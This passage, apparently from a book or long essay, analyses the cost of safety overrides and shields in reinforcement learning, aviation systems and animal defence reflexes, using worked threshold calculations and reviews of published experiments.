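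### Blocking an action after one accident

An override can also grow while the agent is operating. Shahaf Shperberg, Bo Liu and Peter Stone proposed this in 2022 for agents that don't know in advance which actions are catastrophic. When an action proves catastrophic, the system stores it with the state in which it happened, and the shield forbids that combination from then on. Several agents can share these records, so that all of them avoid repeating a mistake that one has made.

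Such a shield needs no model of the danger, which resolves the main objection to the experiments. Unlike a learned penalty, it takes effect after one accident, and no later reward can override the block. But it can't prevent the first accident, so it is unsuitable for harms that must not happen even once.

The earlier illustration shows where it might fit. Suppose three distinct hazards each cause a loss of 100 the first time, and the resulting blocks forgo only 0.1 per episode because they cover only what has already caused harm. The total loss after $T$ episodes is then $300+0.1\,T$, which is less than the fixed override's $0.5\,T$ once $T$ passes 750 and less than the penalty's 2,000 until $T$ reaches 17,000.

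The number of distinct hazards is the weak point of this calculation. A robot with continuous sensors never returns to exactly the same state, so a list of exact matches would protect it from almost nothing. The shield has to extend each block to similar situations, and it is hard to tell from a single accident which similarities matter. *Intrinsic fear*, a related method described by Grbic and Risi, generalises from past catastrophes by training a second network to predict imminent ones. But it then includes the prediction in the agent's learning objective, where reward can again outweigh it.

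A shield that learns from one catastrophe is too strict when the harm was a chance accident. If a useful action goes wrong once in 1,000 tries, a penalty lets the agent weigh the harm against the benefit. The shield forbids the action permanently after the first bad result, so the agent never learns how rare the harm is.

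## What it costs to block an action the agent needed

A shield that permanently forbids an action after one accident may prevent a rare harm but also take away a frequent benefit. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, and on what the agent loses without the action.

### The threshold for a single decision

Suppose an agent proposes an action that will cause harm with probability $p$. If an override blocks the action when it would have been harmless, the agent loses $c$, the benefit it would have had. If the override lets the action through and it does harm, the loss is $H$. Blocking therefore costs $(1-p)\,c$ on average and not blocking costs $p\,H$, so blocking is better when

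$$p>\frac{c}{c+H}$$

With $c=10$ and $H=1{,}000$, the threshold is $10/1{,}010$, just under 1 per cent. If 100 proposals each have a 2 per cent chance of doing harm, blocking them all forgoes an expected 980 in benefits and prevents an expected 2,000 in harm. Blocking is the right decision every time, although about 98 of the 100 blocks are false blocks.

A designer who sets a risk limit for a single decision also decides how heavily to weigh harm against benefit. A limit of 5 per cent is right if the harm is 19 times as large as the benefit, 1 per cent if it is 99 times as large, and 0.1 per cent if it is 999 times as large. A limit of zero is right only if no benefit could make up for the harm, or if the blocked actions have no benefit.

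### The smoke detector principle

A version of this rule in evolutionary medicine explains why the body raises so many false alarms. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) considers an animal that hears a noise a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds $100/10{,}000$, or 1 per cent. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary, which Nesse considers normal. People accept smoke detectors that go off when toast burns for the same reason.

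The 99 per cent figure applies to noises right at the threshold. An animal also runs from noises that almost certainly come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. If it runs from 900 noises that each have a 2 per cent chance of coming from a lion and 100 that each have a 50 per cent chance, about 68 of the 1,000 will come from lions, and about 93 per cent of its escapes will be false alarms.

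Nesse's threshold is the cost of responding divided by the cost of an attack, without the extra $c$ in the denominator, because the animal spends the calories whether or not there is a lion. An override that blocks an action loses the action's benefit only if the action would have been harmless. Fleeing usually involves both kinds of cost. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which models when animals should flee and call, counts the energy an animal uses to flee and the feeding it could have continued if no predator was there. If $e$ is the energy and $m$ the lost meal, the animal should flee when

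$$p>\frac{e+m}{H+m}$$

If escaping doesn't mean losing a meal, this reduces to Nesse's rule. If escaping uses no energy, it becomes the rule for blocking an action. The two rules give almost the same answer when the harm is much larger than the loss from preventing it, but they differ when the harm and the loss are similar. Escaping is never worthwhile if it always does as much harm as the attack would, but blocking an action can still be right when the action's benefit equals the harm.

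Medicine offers some indirect support. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* notes that drugs that suppress pain, cough or inflammation are often safe, and argues that this is a sign the body produces more of these responses than it needs. The exceptions also fit the principle, such as the patients Nesse mentions who develop pneumonia after surgery because medication suppressed their cough too much. But these observations don't show that evolution has set any threshold at the best level, since nobody has measured the harms on a common scale.

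Better information reduces false alarms without making the animal or agent less safe. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of proposed actions are dangerous and that a sensor scores each one. The scores for harmless and dangerous actions each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is higher for dangerous actions. With $c=10$ and $H=1{,}000$, the best cut-off is almost exactly midway between the two averages.

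| Distance between the averages | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through | Share of blocks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 98% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 88% |

The best sensor in the table makes less than a quarter as many mistakes of each kind as the worst, but seven out of eight of its blocks are still false because harmless proposals are 99 times as common as dangerous ones. A high share of false blocks is therefore weak evidence that an override is badly designed. Better measures are the share of harmless actions it blocks and how valuable those actions were.

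Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and enforcement software can check each call against a set of rules before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports that rules written by a language model for simulated household robots caught 70.96 per cent of the hazards with a precision of 95.56 per cent, so about 4 per cent of the blocks were false. That share would be much higher for a robot that rarely proposed dangerous actions. If half of the test cases were dangerous, the rules blocked about 3.3 per cent of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the rules would block about 33 harmless actions for every 0.7 dangerous ones. Another measure is how many tasks the agent finishes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that an agent with enforced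 security policies completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Some of this gap may come from the agent's different design and not from blocked calls.

### When the blocked action would have protected the agent

The threshold rises steeply if the agent needs the blocked action to avoid another harm. Suppose a lorry is about to hit a car, and the driver can escape only by swerving across a solid line. The swerve has a 2 per cent chance of causing an equally bad collision on the other side. Blocking a successful swerve now costs as much as allowing a bad one, so $c$ equals $H$ and the threshold is

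$$\frac{H}{H+H}=50\%$$

An override that keeps the old threshold of 1 per cent blocks the swerve, which has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a collision, even though a collision is certain if the agent doesn't swerve.

A fixed limit works badly here because it judges an action's risk without comparing it with the risk of the alternative. Many shields face this problem once the agent has left the winning region and no action meets the limit. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designer has to define a fallback for such states, which can be a predefined action, such as braking, or whichever action is safest at the time. For the driver, braking leads to the collision with the lorry. A shield that allows only the safest action would permit the swerve only if its rule counted both collisions.

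### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

An override need not reduce the reward an agent can eventually earn, although engineers often assume it does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a sufficiently permissive override, an agent can earn as much as the best policy that never fails.

They define safety without exceptions, so the probability of ever reaching a failure state must be exactly zero. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states within which the agent can stay out of failure forever. It plays the same part as a shield's winning region, but it depends on what can happen in the real environment instead of what an abstraction allows. In each of these states, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains every action that is certain to keep the agent in $\Omega^*$. A *perfect filter* $\phi$ turns each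 proposal into an executed action and meets two conditions:

$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every proposal } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The shield leaves the agent's proposed action unchanged if it is safe. Otherwise, it substitutes any safe action.

Suppose an agent has two safe actions, worth 4 and 7, and an unsafe one that would have been worth 9. The filter replaces the unsafe action with the one worth 4. The three proposals are then worth 4, 7 and 4, and the best of them is worth 7, just like the best safe action. The proof generalises this to all states and future rewards. Take any estimate $V$ of the value of later states, and let $Q_V(s,a)$ be the reward for executing $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value that $V$ gives, on average, to the next state. Then

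$$\max_{a}\,Q_V\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{b\,\in\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}Q_V(s,b)$$

The left side is the most an agent can get by choosing a proposal, and the right side is the most it can get by choosing a safe action. They are equal because the filter can execute every safe action and nothing else. Each repetition of the calculation on either side shrinks the error in $V$ by the factor $\gamma$, so both sides converge to the same values. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

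The theorem also guarantees safety throughout training. The learning algorithm converges, as it does with any fixed override, if its usual conditions hold, such as trying enough different actions.

The assumptions are strict:

- A perfect filter exists, and neither the filter nor the environment changes over time.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent discounts later ones.
- The set $\Omega^*$ isn't empty, and every training episode starts inside it.

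Oh and colleagues write of a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the definition in their proof requires the most permissive one possible. The same argument would work for a safe filter that blocks some harmless actions, as long as it always leaves at least one of the best safe actions available. Such a filter doesn't reduce the agent's long-run performance. For example, the water tank's shield could forbid opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93, and the agent would lose nothing if the best policy never opens it above 80. The effect of a false block therefore depends on which action the filter blocks, and many false blocks can reduce performance less than a single one that removes the only best safe action.

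### How the theorem fared in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two driven wheels. In one task, the car had to reach a goal inside a square wall without hitting four pillars. In the other, it had to drive as fast as possible along the edge of a circle while staying inside a wall. They trained each version with five random seeds.

Neither of their filters was perfect. Both used a fallback policy learned in the simulator. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. The other, a *rollout filter*, simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allowed the action if the simulated car slowed almost to a standstill in that time without an accident. This filter has a safety guarantee because a stationary car stays safe in these tasks.

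The agents with the rollout filter had no violations in either task. Agents with the other filter had some, but fewer than agents trained with constrained policy optimisation or ordinary SAC agents whose episodes ended when they hit something. In the goal task, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as the SAC agent. In the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter earned clearly more than all the others. Constrained policy optimisation learned much more slowly, and Oh and colleagues trained it beyond the common budget to see its final performance. It then matched the other methods in the goal task but still earned less than the agent with the rollout filter in the circle task.

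These results show that an imperfect filter doesn't have to reduce reward. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because nobody knows what the best safe policy would earn in these tasks. The rollout filter also blocks actions that a better fallback policy could have made safe, so it doesn't meet the definition of a perfect filter. Its success is consistent with the looser condition that a good safe action must remain available. The experiments don't tighten the filter step by step until the reward falls, so they don't show how cautious a filter can be before it reduces reward.

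The filters also had more preparation than the agents. Training the fallback policy took 2 million simulated steps, compared with budgets of 100,000 and 150,000 steps for the two tasks. Oh and colleagues also tried several safety margins for the neural-network filter and kept the one that best combined high reward with few violations. They point out that a filter can serve any number of tasks in the same environment, which would spread the preparation across them.

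### How a shield comes to forbid too much

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, not with a policy that accepts a small risk, which can earn much more reward. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to deliver a package among buildings, and in each cell of its map the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. Shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent over 20 steps still let it fly between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls. A shield that allowed no risk forced it to take the longest route, all the way round, and it earned less reward. That shield could still satisfy the theorem, because a policy that never risks a collision also has to take the long route.

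Other losses arise because real shields are not perfect filters. A common cause is a coarse abstraction. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide has to pass through a 1-metre gap, and its map is divided into 1-metre squares. If the gap runs from 0.3 to 1.3 metres on the map's scale, it spans two squares that each contain part of a wall. An abstraction that forbids every square with a wall in it blocks the whole gap. With 0.25-metre squares, the stretch from 0.5 to 1.25 metres is free, and the robot fits through.

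A shield based on a worst-case model blocks actions because of events that hardly ever happen. Sometimes this extra caution doesn't lower the agent's reward. In a second demonstration in the same overview, the shield is designed as if another drone were trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided, and its final reward was similar to that of an unshielded agent that had learned to avoid collisions. Assuming the worst lowers the reward a lot only if the imaginary opponent can block every useful route.

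Partial sensing has a similar effect. Suppose a drone is flying in fog near a mast that could be in any of ten directions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being clear. A shield that must rule out a collision can allow only actions that are safe in all ten cases, so the drone can only hover. Hovering drains the battery, and if the shield must also rule out a forced landing, the drone may have no safe action. Computing the exact set of safe actions in such problems is hard and sometimes impossible, so practical shields underestimate it, which causes more false blocks.

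The rule itself can also be wrong, even if the model and sensors are perfect. For example, a rule that a rescue robot must never open a fire door usually makes sense, but it would be wrong when somebody is trapped behind one.

### A robot that can't leave the storeroom

A safety margin that looks reasonable can block an agent's only exit. For example, a delivery robot starts in a storeroom whose one door opens onto a corridor used by forklift trucks. The robot needs 2 seconds to cross the corridor and can see 10 metres in each direction. A forklift just out of sight would have to drive faster than $10/2=5$ metres per second to reach the robot before it finishes crossing, and site rules limit forklifts to 3 metres per second.

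If the abstraction uses the site's speed limit, a forklift needs at least 3.3 seconds to arrive, so the robot may cross whenever it sees an empty corridor. A cautious designer instead enters the forklifts' top speed, 6 metres per second, which cuts the minimum arrival time to 1.7 seconds.

| Position | "Cross" | "Wait" | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door, forklift in sight | A collision is possible | Safe | Wait |
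| At the door, corridor empty, limit of 3 m/s | Safe | Safe | Cross or wait |
| At the door, corridor empty, limit of 6 m/s | A collision is possible | Safe | Wait |

With the higher speed, the robot can never leave the storeroom. The shield works as its designer intended, and the safety record is perfect. The algorithm that computes the shield raises no error, because the winning region contains the storeroom, where the robot can wait forever.

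Suppose each delivery is worth 10, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and one crossing in 100,000 meets a speeding forklift. Blocking a crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is above about 1 per cent, roughly a thousand times the actual risk. At 100 deliveries a day, the shield gives up 1,000 each day to prevent an expected loss of 1.

Suppose the storeroom catches fire and the robot, which also costs 1,000 to replace, will burn if it stays. The benefit of crossing now equals the cost of a collision, so the threshold is 50 per cent. The shield still makes the robot wait, because its rule covers collisions but not fire. Adding fire to the rule wouldn't solve the problem, because crossing and waiting could then both lead to a violation. No winning position would remain at the door, so the outcome would depend on the fallback, and the robot would burn if the fallback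 were to stop.

The theorem does not solve this design's problem. If forklifts speed even rarely, the best policy that never risks a collision also stays in the storeroom, so a perfect filter would let the agent match that policy by earning nothing. If forklifts never speed, crossing is safe, so a shield that blocks it isn't perfect and the theorem doesn't apply. In both cases, the robot stays in the storeroom until somebody relaxes the shield.

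### Innate responses that defeat their purpose

An innate response can also keep an animal from doing what would help it. After only one or two electric shocks, rats learn to jump out of a box to avoid the next one. But they can fail to learn to press a lever that prevents the shock, even after several thousand trials, though they readily learn to press one for food.

The psychologist Robert Bolles explained this difference in *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970). He proposed that a frightened animal falls back on a small set of innate defences, which for a rat are fleeing, freezing and fighting. If one of these prevents the shock, the animal learns quickly, mainly because the shocks suppress the other defences. Pressing a lever isn't one of a rat's innate defences, so a frightened rat seldom tries it and has little chance to discover that it works.

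On this account, fear works much like a pre-action shield whose list of allowed actions leaves out pressing the lever. The restriction probably helped wild rats survive, because a rat that learns by trial and error how to respond to a predator may die at the first failure. In the laboratory, though, the missing action is the one that would protect the animal, so the animal suffers the full harm. The restriction isn't absolute. In one set of experiments, animals kept failing to learn to jump a hurdle to escape, but they did better if the experimenters punished them for staying still in a single early trial.

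A response can also fail because the environment reverses its effect. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry chicks a few days old in a straight runway with a familiar food cup, which a motor moved whenever the chick moved. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick in the same direction. If one of these chicks stood 7.6 centimetres from the cup and walked that distance towards it, the gap doubled. If it walked the same distance away, the cup caught up with it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could still reach it by walking towards it but had to walk further than usual.

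The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days. A trial counted as a success if the chick reached the cup within a minute. For half the chicks in each group, everything they could see moved with the cup.

| What moved | Success when it moved twice as far | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and all visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |

Most chicks in the reversed condition kept chasing the cup away. When the motor was switched off on the last day, they reached the food in almost every trial, so hunger or weakness can't explain their failures. In the group where only the cup moved, some chicks initially learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape that marked the right spot. Later they began to turn towards the food too early, which drove it away, and they did worse than before.

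One chick found a way round the problem. It faced the side wall, held its head up and sidestepped until it saw a piece of tape hanging above the cup, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded in all but 6 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did. Hershberger concludes that it succeeded by keeping its eyes off the food.

The experiment tested approach, not defence, so it provides little evidence about how often defensive reflexes misfire. The chicks had also practised eating from the cup, which may have strengthened their habit of walking towards it. Hershberger proposes that the chick automatically acts to make the food look larger. When the effect of its steps is reversed, each correction makes the food look smaller and prompts another. Still, the result shows how long an automatic response can persist even when it fails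 in most trials and a simple alternative exists.

People show a milder version of the same conflict. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, showed 47 adults four abstract images. With two of the images, participants could win £1, in one case by pressing a button and in the other by not pressing it. With the other two, they could avoid losing £1, again by pressing in one case and not pressing in the other. They had to learn by trial and error what each image required. The correct choice led to the better outcome 80 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 20 per cent.

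The participants were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than at holding back to win. To explain this, Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models of learning. The one that fitted best gives the button press a weight of

$$W(\text{go})=Q(\text{go})+b+\pi V$$

where $Q(\text{go})$ is the learned value of pressing, $b$ a general tendency to press, and $V$ the average outcome the person has come to expect from the image. The number $\pi$ sets the strength of the Pavlovian bias. An image that promises a win encourages pressing, and one that threatens a loss discourages it, whether or not pressing helps. The weight of not pressing is simply its learned value.

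This bias can undo a person's progress. Someone who has learned to hold back for a reward and now wins 80 per cent of the time has a $V$ of 0.8, with learned values of 0.8 for holding back and 0.2 for pressing. If $b$ is 0.2 and $\pi$ is 0.5, the weight of pressing is $0.2+0.2+0.5\times0.8=0.8$, and the two options are level again. As the person wins more often, the image predicts more reward, which strengthens the pull towards the wrong response.

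Only 26 of the 47 participants met the researchers' standard for learning all four images, which was at least 60 per cent correct overall and 80 per cent in the second half for every image. The cut-off was arbitrary, and each image appeared only 60 times, so some of the other participants might have met it with more practice. For some people, though, the bias seems to make the correct response much harder to learn.

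The direction of the bias varies between species. Jones, Paul and colleagues (2017), in *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice*, trained both animals on a similar task. Rats learned to act for a reward and hold back to avoid punishment, but failed to learn the reverse. Mice did the opposite. The same task can therefore work against one species' innate responses and suit another's. Jones and colleagues suggest that differences in foraging, avoiding predators and general activity may partly explain this.

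### Overriding a human pilot

Aircraft provide the clearest cases of an engineered override acting against a person. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots tried to climb. The accidents killed 346 people. MCAS moved the horizontal tail when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one per flight.

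The 2019 final accident report by Indonesia's transport safety committee describes how this failed on Lion Air Flight 610. The left sensor gave readings about 21 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS relied on the left. The pilots could stop it briefly with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on this aircraft, but MCAS bypassed that interruption.

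An unnecessary nose-down command near the ground can do as much harm as the stall it is meant to prevent, so the system should act only if danger is more likely than not. An extreme reading from one sensor is poor evidence of danger when the other sensor contradicts it, because the first sensor may be faulty. MCAS acted on such a reading as if a false alarm would do little harm. The changes the US Federal Aviation Administration required in 2020 address both the poor evidence and the harm a false alarm can do. The revised system compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and never so strongly that the pilot can't overcome it by pulling on the column.

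The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system treated false alarms as a main concern from the beginning, and ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an automatic climb could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when pulling up would still work. By then, a pilot in control would normally have pulled up, so a collision is very likely and few interventions are unnecessary. The pilot can also cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

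This late trigger leaves little margin for error. If the terrain map is wrong or the aircraft can't pull up as hard as predicted, it may crash when an earlier response might have saved it. The designers accepted this risk because pilots had to be willing to leave the system switched on.

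## Overrides that can be turned down

The F-16 pilot's switch is a simple form of *gating*, which means adjusting the strength or threshold of an override according to circumstances. Gating can reduce false blocks, but it can also switch off protection the agent needs.

### How animals adjust their reflexes

The lateral giant neurons that trigger a crayfish's fast tail-flip become harder to excite while the animal is held or eating. A held crayfish can't flip away, and one that flips while eating may lose its food. Franklin Krasne and Jeffrey Wine reported in 1975 that restraint suppresses the tail-flip, and that the suppression depends on signals from further forward in the nervous system. Krasne's group later distinguished two kinds of inhibition. The kind that acts during restraint reaches the outer branches of the neuron, where it competes with incoming touch signals, so a hard enough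 tap can still trigger a flip. The other kind acts just after the neuron has fired, close to where its impulses start, and briefly prevents any tap from making it fire again.

The mammalian brain influences the withdrawal reflex in a similar way. The spinal cord can pull back a limb by itself, but a pathway from the periaqueductal grey, which also starts a mouse's escape, runs through the lower brainstem to the cord and adjusts the strength of the reflex. In 1969 David Reynolds operated on awake rats, using only electrical stimulation of this region to suppress their reactions to pain. Howard Fields and colleagues later recorded two types of brainstem neuron. *Off-cells* dampen pain signals in the cord and stop firing just before a rat pulls away from heat, while *on-cells* strengthen the signals and become active at that moment.

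Hunger and thirst also reduce some kinds of pain. According to Mahajan and Seymour, Goldstein and colleagues traced the effect to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem area that receives pain signals from the body. Both needs act there on neurons with receptors for neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule that controls how much of the pain input takes effect. In an earlier study of mice, Amber Alhadeff and colleagues (2018) found that hunger suppressed responses to lasting inflammatory pain but left responses to brief pain intact. A hungry mouse with a sore paw can therefore look for food instead of resting, which could make it miss a meal. It still pulls the paw away from a hot surface, since doing so takes almost no time or effort.

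In *Overwriting an instinct*, Sara Mederos and colleagues (2025) showed that mice can also learn to stop fleeing to shelter from an expanding overhead shadow, after seeing it repeatedly without being attacked. The mice needed certain higher visual areas of the cortex to learn this, but not to retain it. The lasting change was in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain with neurons that inhibit escape. During learning, signalling molecules called endocannabinoids caused a lasting drop in the inhibition these neurons receive, so the neurons responded more strongly to the shadow and suppressed the escape.

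However, harmless experience is weak evidence against a rare danger. In Nesse's example, an animal should flee if the chance of an attack exceeds 1 per cent. If 5 per cent of shadows belonged to an attacking bird, a mouse would still have a 21 per cent chance of seeing 30 harmless ones in a row. The mouse would need to see 299 in a row to rule out a rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. An animal that learns faster than this has to rely on other evidence, such as the place it is in, or accept some risk.

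### A fear system with an adjustable weight

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, ask whether an agent does better if its fear weakens as it gets to know its surroundings. Their model combines two learners. One is an ordinary Q-learner, which estimates $Q(s,a)$ from rewards and punishments together. The other is a fear system, which learns only from punishments and estimates $V_p(s)$, the total pain to expect from state $s$. A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 combines them into a score for each action:

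$$
\rho(s,a)=
\begin{cases}
(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)+\omega\,V_p(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is a withdrawal action}\\
(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The agent turns these scores into probabilities with the formula given for the Pavlovian bias. Suppose the earlier animal, for which approaching food is worth 2 and withdrawing 0, expects a pain of 1. With $\tau=1$, it withdraws 12 per cent of the time if $\omega$ is 0, 38 per cent if $\omega$ is 0.5 and 67 per cent if $\omega$ is 0.9. Even if $\omega$ is 1, it still approaches 27 per cent of the time. The fear system is therefore soft, like any Pavlovian bias, and no value of $\omega$ rules out a fatal action or limits the total pain.

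Raising $\omega$ strengthens withdrawal and also weakens everything the Q-learner has learned, including where the goal is. In the flexible version of the model, recent prediction errors set the weight. If $\delta$ is the Q-learner's latest error, the model keeps a running average $\Omega$ of its size and scales it:

$$
\Omega_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_\Omega\,\alpha)\,\Omega_t+\alpha_\Omega\,\alpha\,|\delta_t|,\qquad \omega_t=\min(\kappa\,\Omega_t,\;1)
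$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\alpha_\Omega$ sets how quickly the average changes, and $\kappa$ converts that average into a weight. In the main simulation these are 0.1, 0.6 and 6.5. If $\Omega$ is 0 and the agent unexpectedly reaches a goal worth 1, $\Omega$ rises to 0.06 and $\omega$ to 0.39. Without further surprises, $\omega$ halves in about 11 updates.

The weight measures surprise rather than danger, so a pleasant surprise makes the agent as cautious as an unpleasant one of the same size. In the simulations $\Omega$ starts at 0, so the agent's first injury comes before it has any extra caution. A harm the agent predicts perfectly produces no error and leaves the weight low. The Q-learner still counts that harm, but can trade it against reward like any other learned penalty.

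### How the weight affected pain and speed

The main simulation is a grid that an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each painful cell subtracts 0.1, and one move in ten goes sideways. Mahajan and colleagues recorded the pain and the number of steps over 1,000 episodes and averaged the results of ten runs.

With a fixed weight, there was a trade-off between safety and speed. Raising $\omega$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent was slow to find the goal, and because an episode continues until it does, it also suffered a lot of pain. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the one with a weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight was high early on and settled at 0.42, because the sideways moves kept causing some surprise.

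This test is fairly generous to the flexible weight. Mahajan and colleagues searched for good values of $\alpha_\Omega$ and $\kappa$ in each environment, and they claim only that some settings ease the conflict between safety and speed. They tested no fixed weight between 0.1 and 0.5, although one in that range might also have done well. The agents had also learned beforehand which actions count as withdrawal, in the same environment with the rewards removed. This earlier stage stands in for evolution, and the totals don't include the pain from it.

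A second simulation shows how constant fear can keep an agent from a larger reward. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm holds a reward of 0.1 and the right arm holds a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward means crossing a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. Because later rewards count for less, the right arm is only slightly better, and an agent without fear went to each side about equally often. Agents with a higher fixed weight on fear went right less often. The Q-learner therefore had fewer chances to learn that the cells leading to the larger reward were valuable, so the fear also distorted what the agent learned about reward.

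In a third maze, with three routes that differed in how painful they were, fixed weights up to 0.7 made the agent safer. Above 0.7, the agent took more steps and suffered more pain, because it wandered through the pain-free cells for so long that its sideways slips into painful ones added up.

Mahajan and colleagues don't claim that any of this requires a separate fear system. A single learner that is more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly. They favour the separate system partly because neuroscientists know which brain areas it involves, and partly because later rewards can't erase its memory of harm.

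### Testing the model with electric shocks

Mahajan and colleagues looked for a flexible weight in people by testing 28 healthy volunteers in virtual-reality headsets. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours, and the volunteer had to touch it or pull their hand back. Two of the colours had a correct response throughout, touching for one and withdrawing for the other. The correct response led to a painful shock 20 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 80 per cent of the time. For the other two colours, the shock came half the time in the first 120 trials, whatever the volunteer did. After that, these colours also had a correct response.

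The volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Choosing at random would have led to about 120, and choosing correctly every time to about 66, so they had clearly learned something. The question was whether fear had pushed them towards withdrawing, and whether it did so less when outcomes became more predictable.

The direct tests of choices and response times gave no statistically significant result. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noisy measures, since a wrong withdrawal may come from fear or from trying something out. They then compared four mathematical models of the volunteers' choices. The simplest learned only from shocks. The second added a constant preference for one of the two responses, the third added a fear system with a fixed weight, and the fourth made that weight flexible. The fourth model predicted the choices best, including when the models also had to predict response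 times. Adding the constant preference, which for most volunteers was for touching, improved the predictions most, followed by making the weight flexible.

This modestly supports the model. Outcomes became more predictable during the task, never less, so a bias that fades with practice, or as people get used to the shocks, would produce much the same result. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include colours whose outcomes become less predictable. Skin conductance and brain recordings might have provided independent evidence of fear, but the volunteers' movements made them too noisy to use.

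If the model is right, some anxiety and chronic pain may come from a weight that fails to fall when the world becomes predictable, rather than one that is always too high. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that treatment could then focus on helping patients tell which situations they can control. They also note that stress can suppress pain, an effect their model leaves out. Uncertainty may make a frightened animal more cautious while stress makes it less sensitive to injury, so an animal's caution probably depends on several gates that can work against one another.

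### Re-estimating a shield from data

The engineering method closest to this model also starts cautiously and relaxes as the agent learns. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield whose designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The system counts outcomes while the agent learns and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The map of possible transitions, the safety rule, the 5 per cent risk limit and the 100-step horizon stay fixed.

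The shield's caution depends on how it handles uncertainty. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield can keep blocking the action, because a blocked action yields no new data that would narrow the range. The default design therefore lets the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps, on average, and pick at random from all actions. When these random choices also had to obey the shield, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

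The tests used 100 runs per setting. In a task where the more rewarding of two roads is dangerous, 40 per cent of the unshielded agent's final episodes were unsafe, compared with none for the agent with the adaptive shield. In a task near a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99 to 4 per cent, but it also reduced the agent's reward from 30 to 8. An agent whose shield had the true probabilities was about as safe and earned 20, so much of the lost reward was due to uncertainty about the probabilities.

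The adaptive shield did less well in an aircraft task, where the final policy was unsafe in 8 per cent of episodes, above the limit of 5 per cent. The agent visited high-reward states more often, so the system had more data about them and narrower ranges for its estimates of their risk. Rarely visited states looked more dangerous even if they were safer, so the agent's pursuit of reward influenced which actions the shield allowed.

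Only one of the three ways to estimate the probabilities comes with a guarantee when data is limited. It gives ranges that contain all the true probabilities with a confidence the designer chooses, which was 90 per cent in the tests. The default method has no such guarantee, although its estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every transition often enough. Neither method covers the random choices that bypass the shield.

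A possible extension is to start with an optimistic shield and make it stricter over time, which is the opposite of what a cautious animal does. This would speed up exploration early, when the agent knows least about the dangers, so it suits tasks where early accidents do little harm.

### Switching between rules

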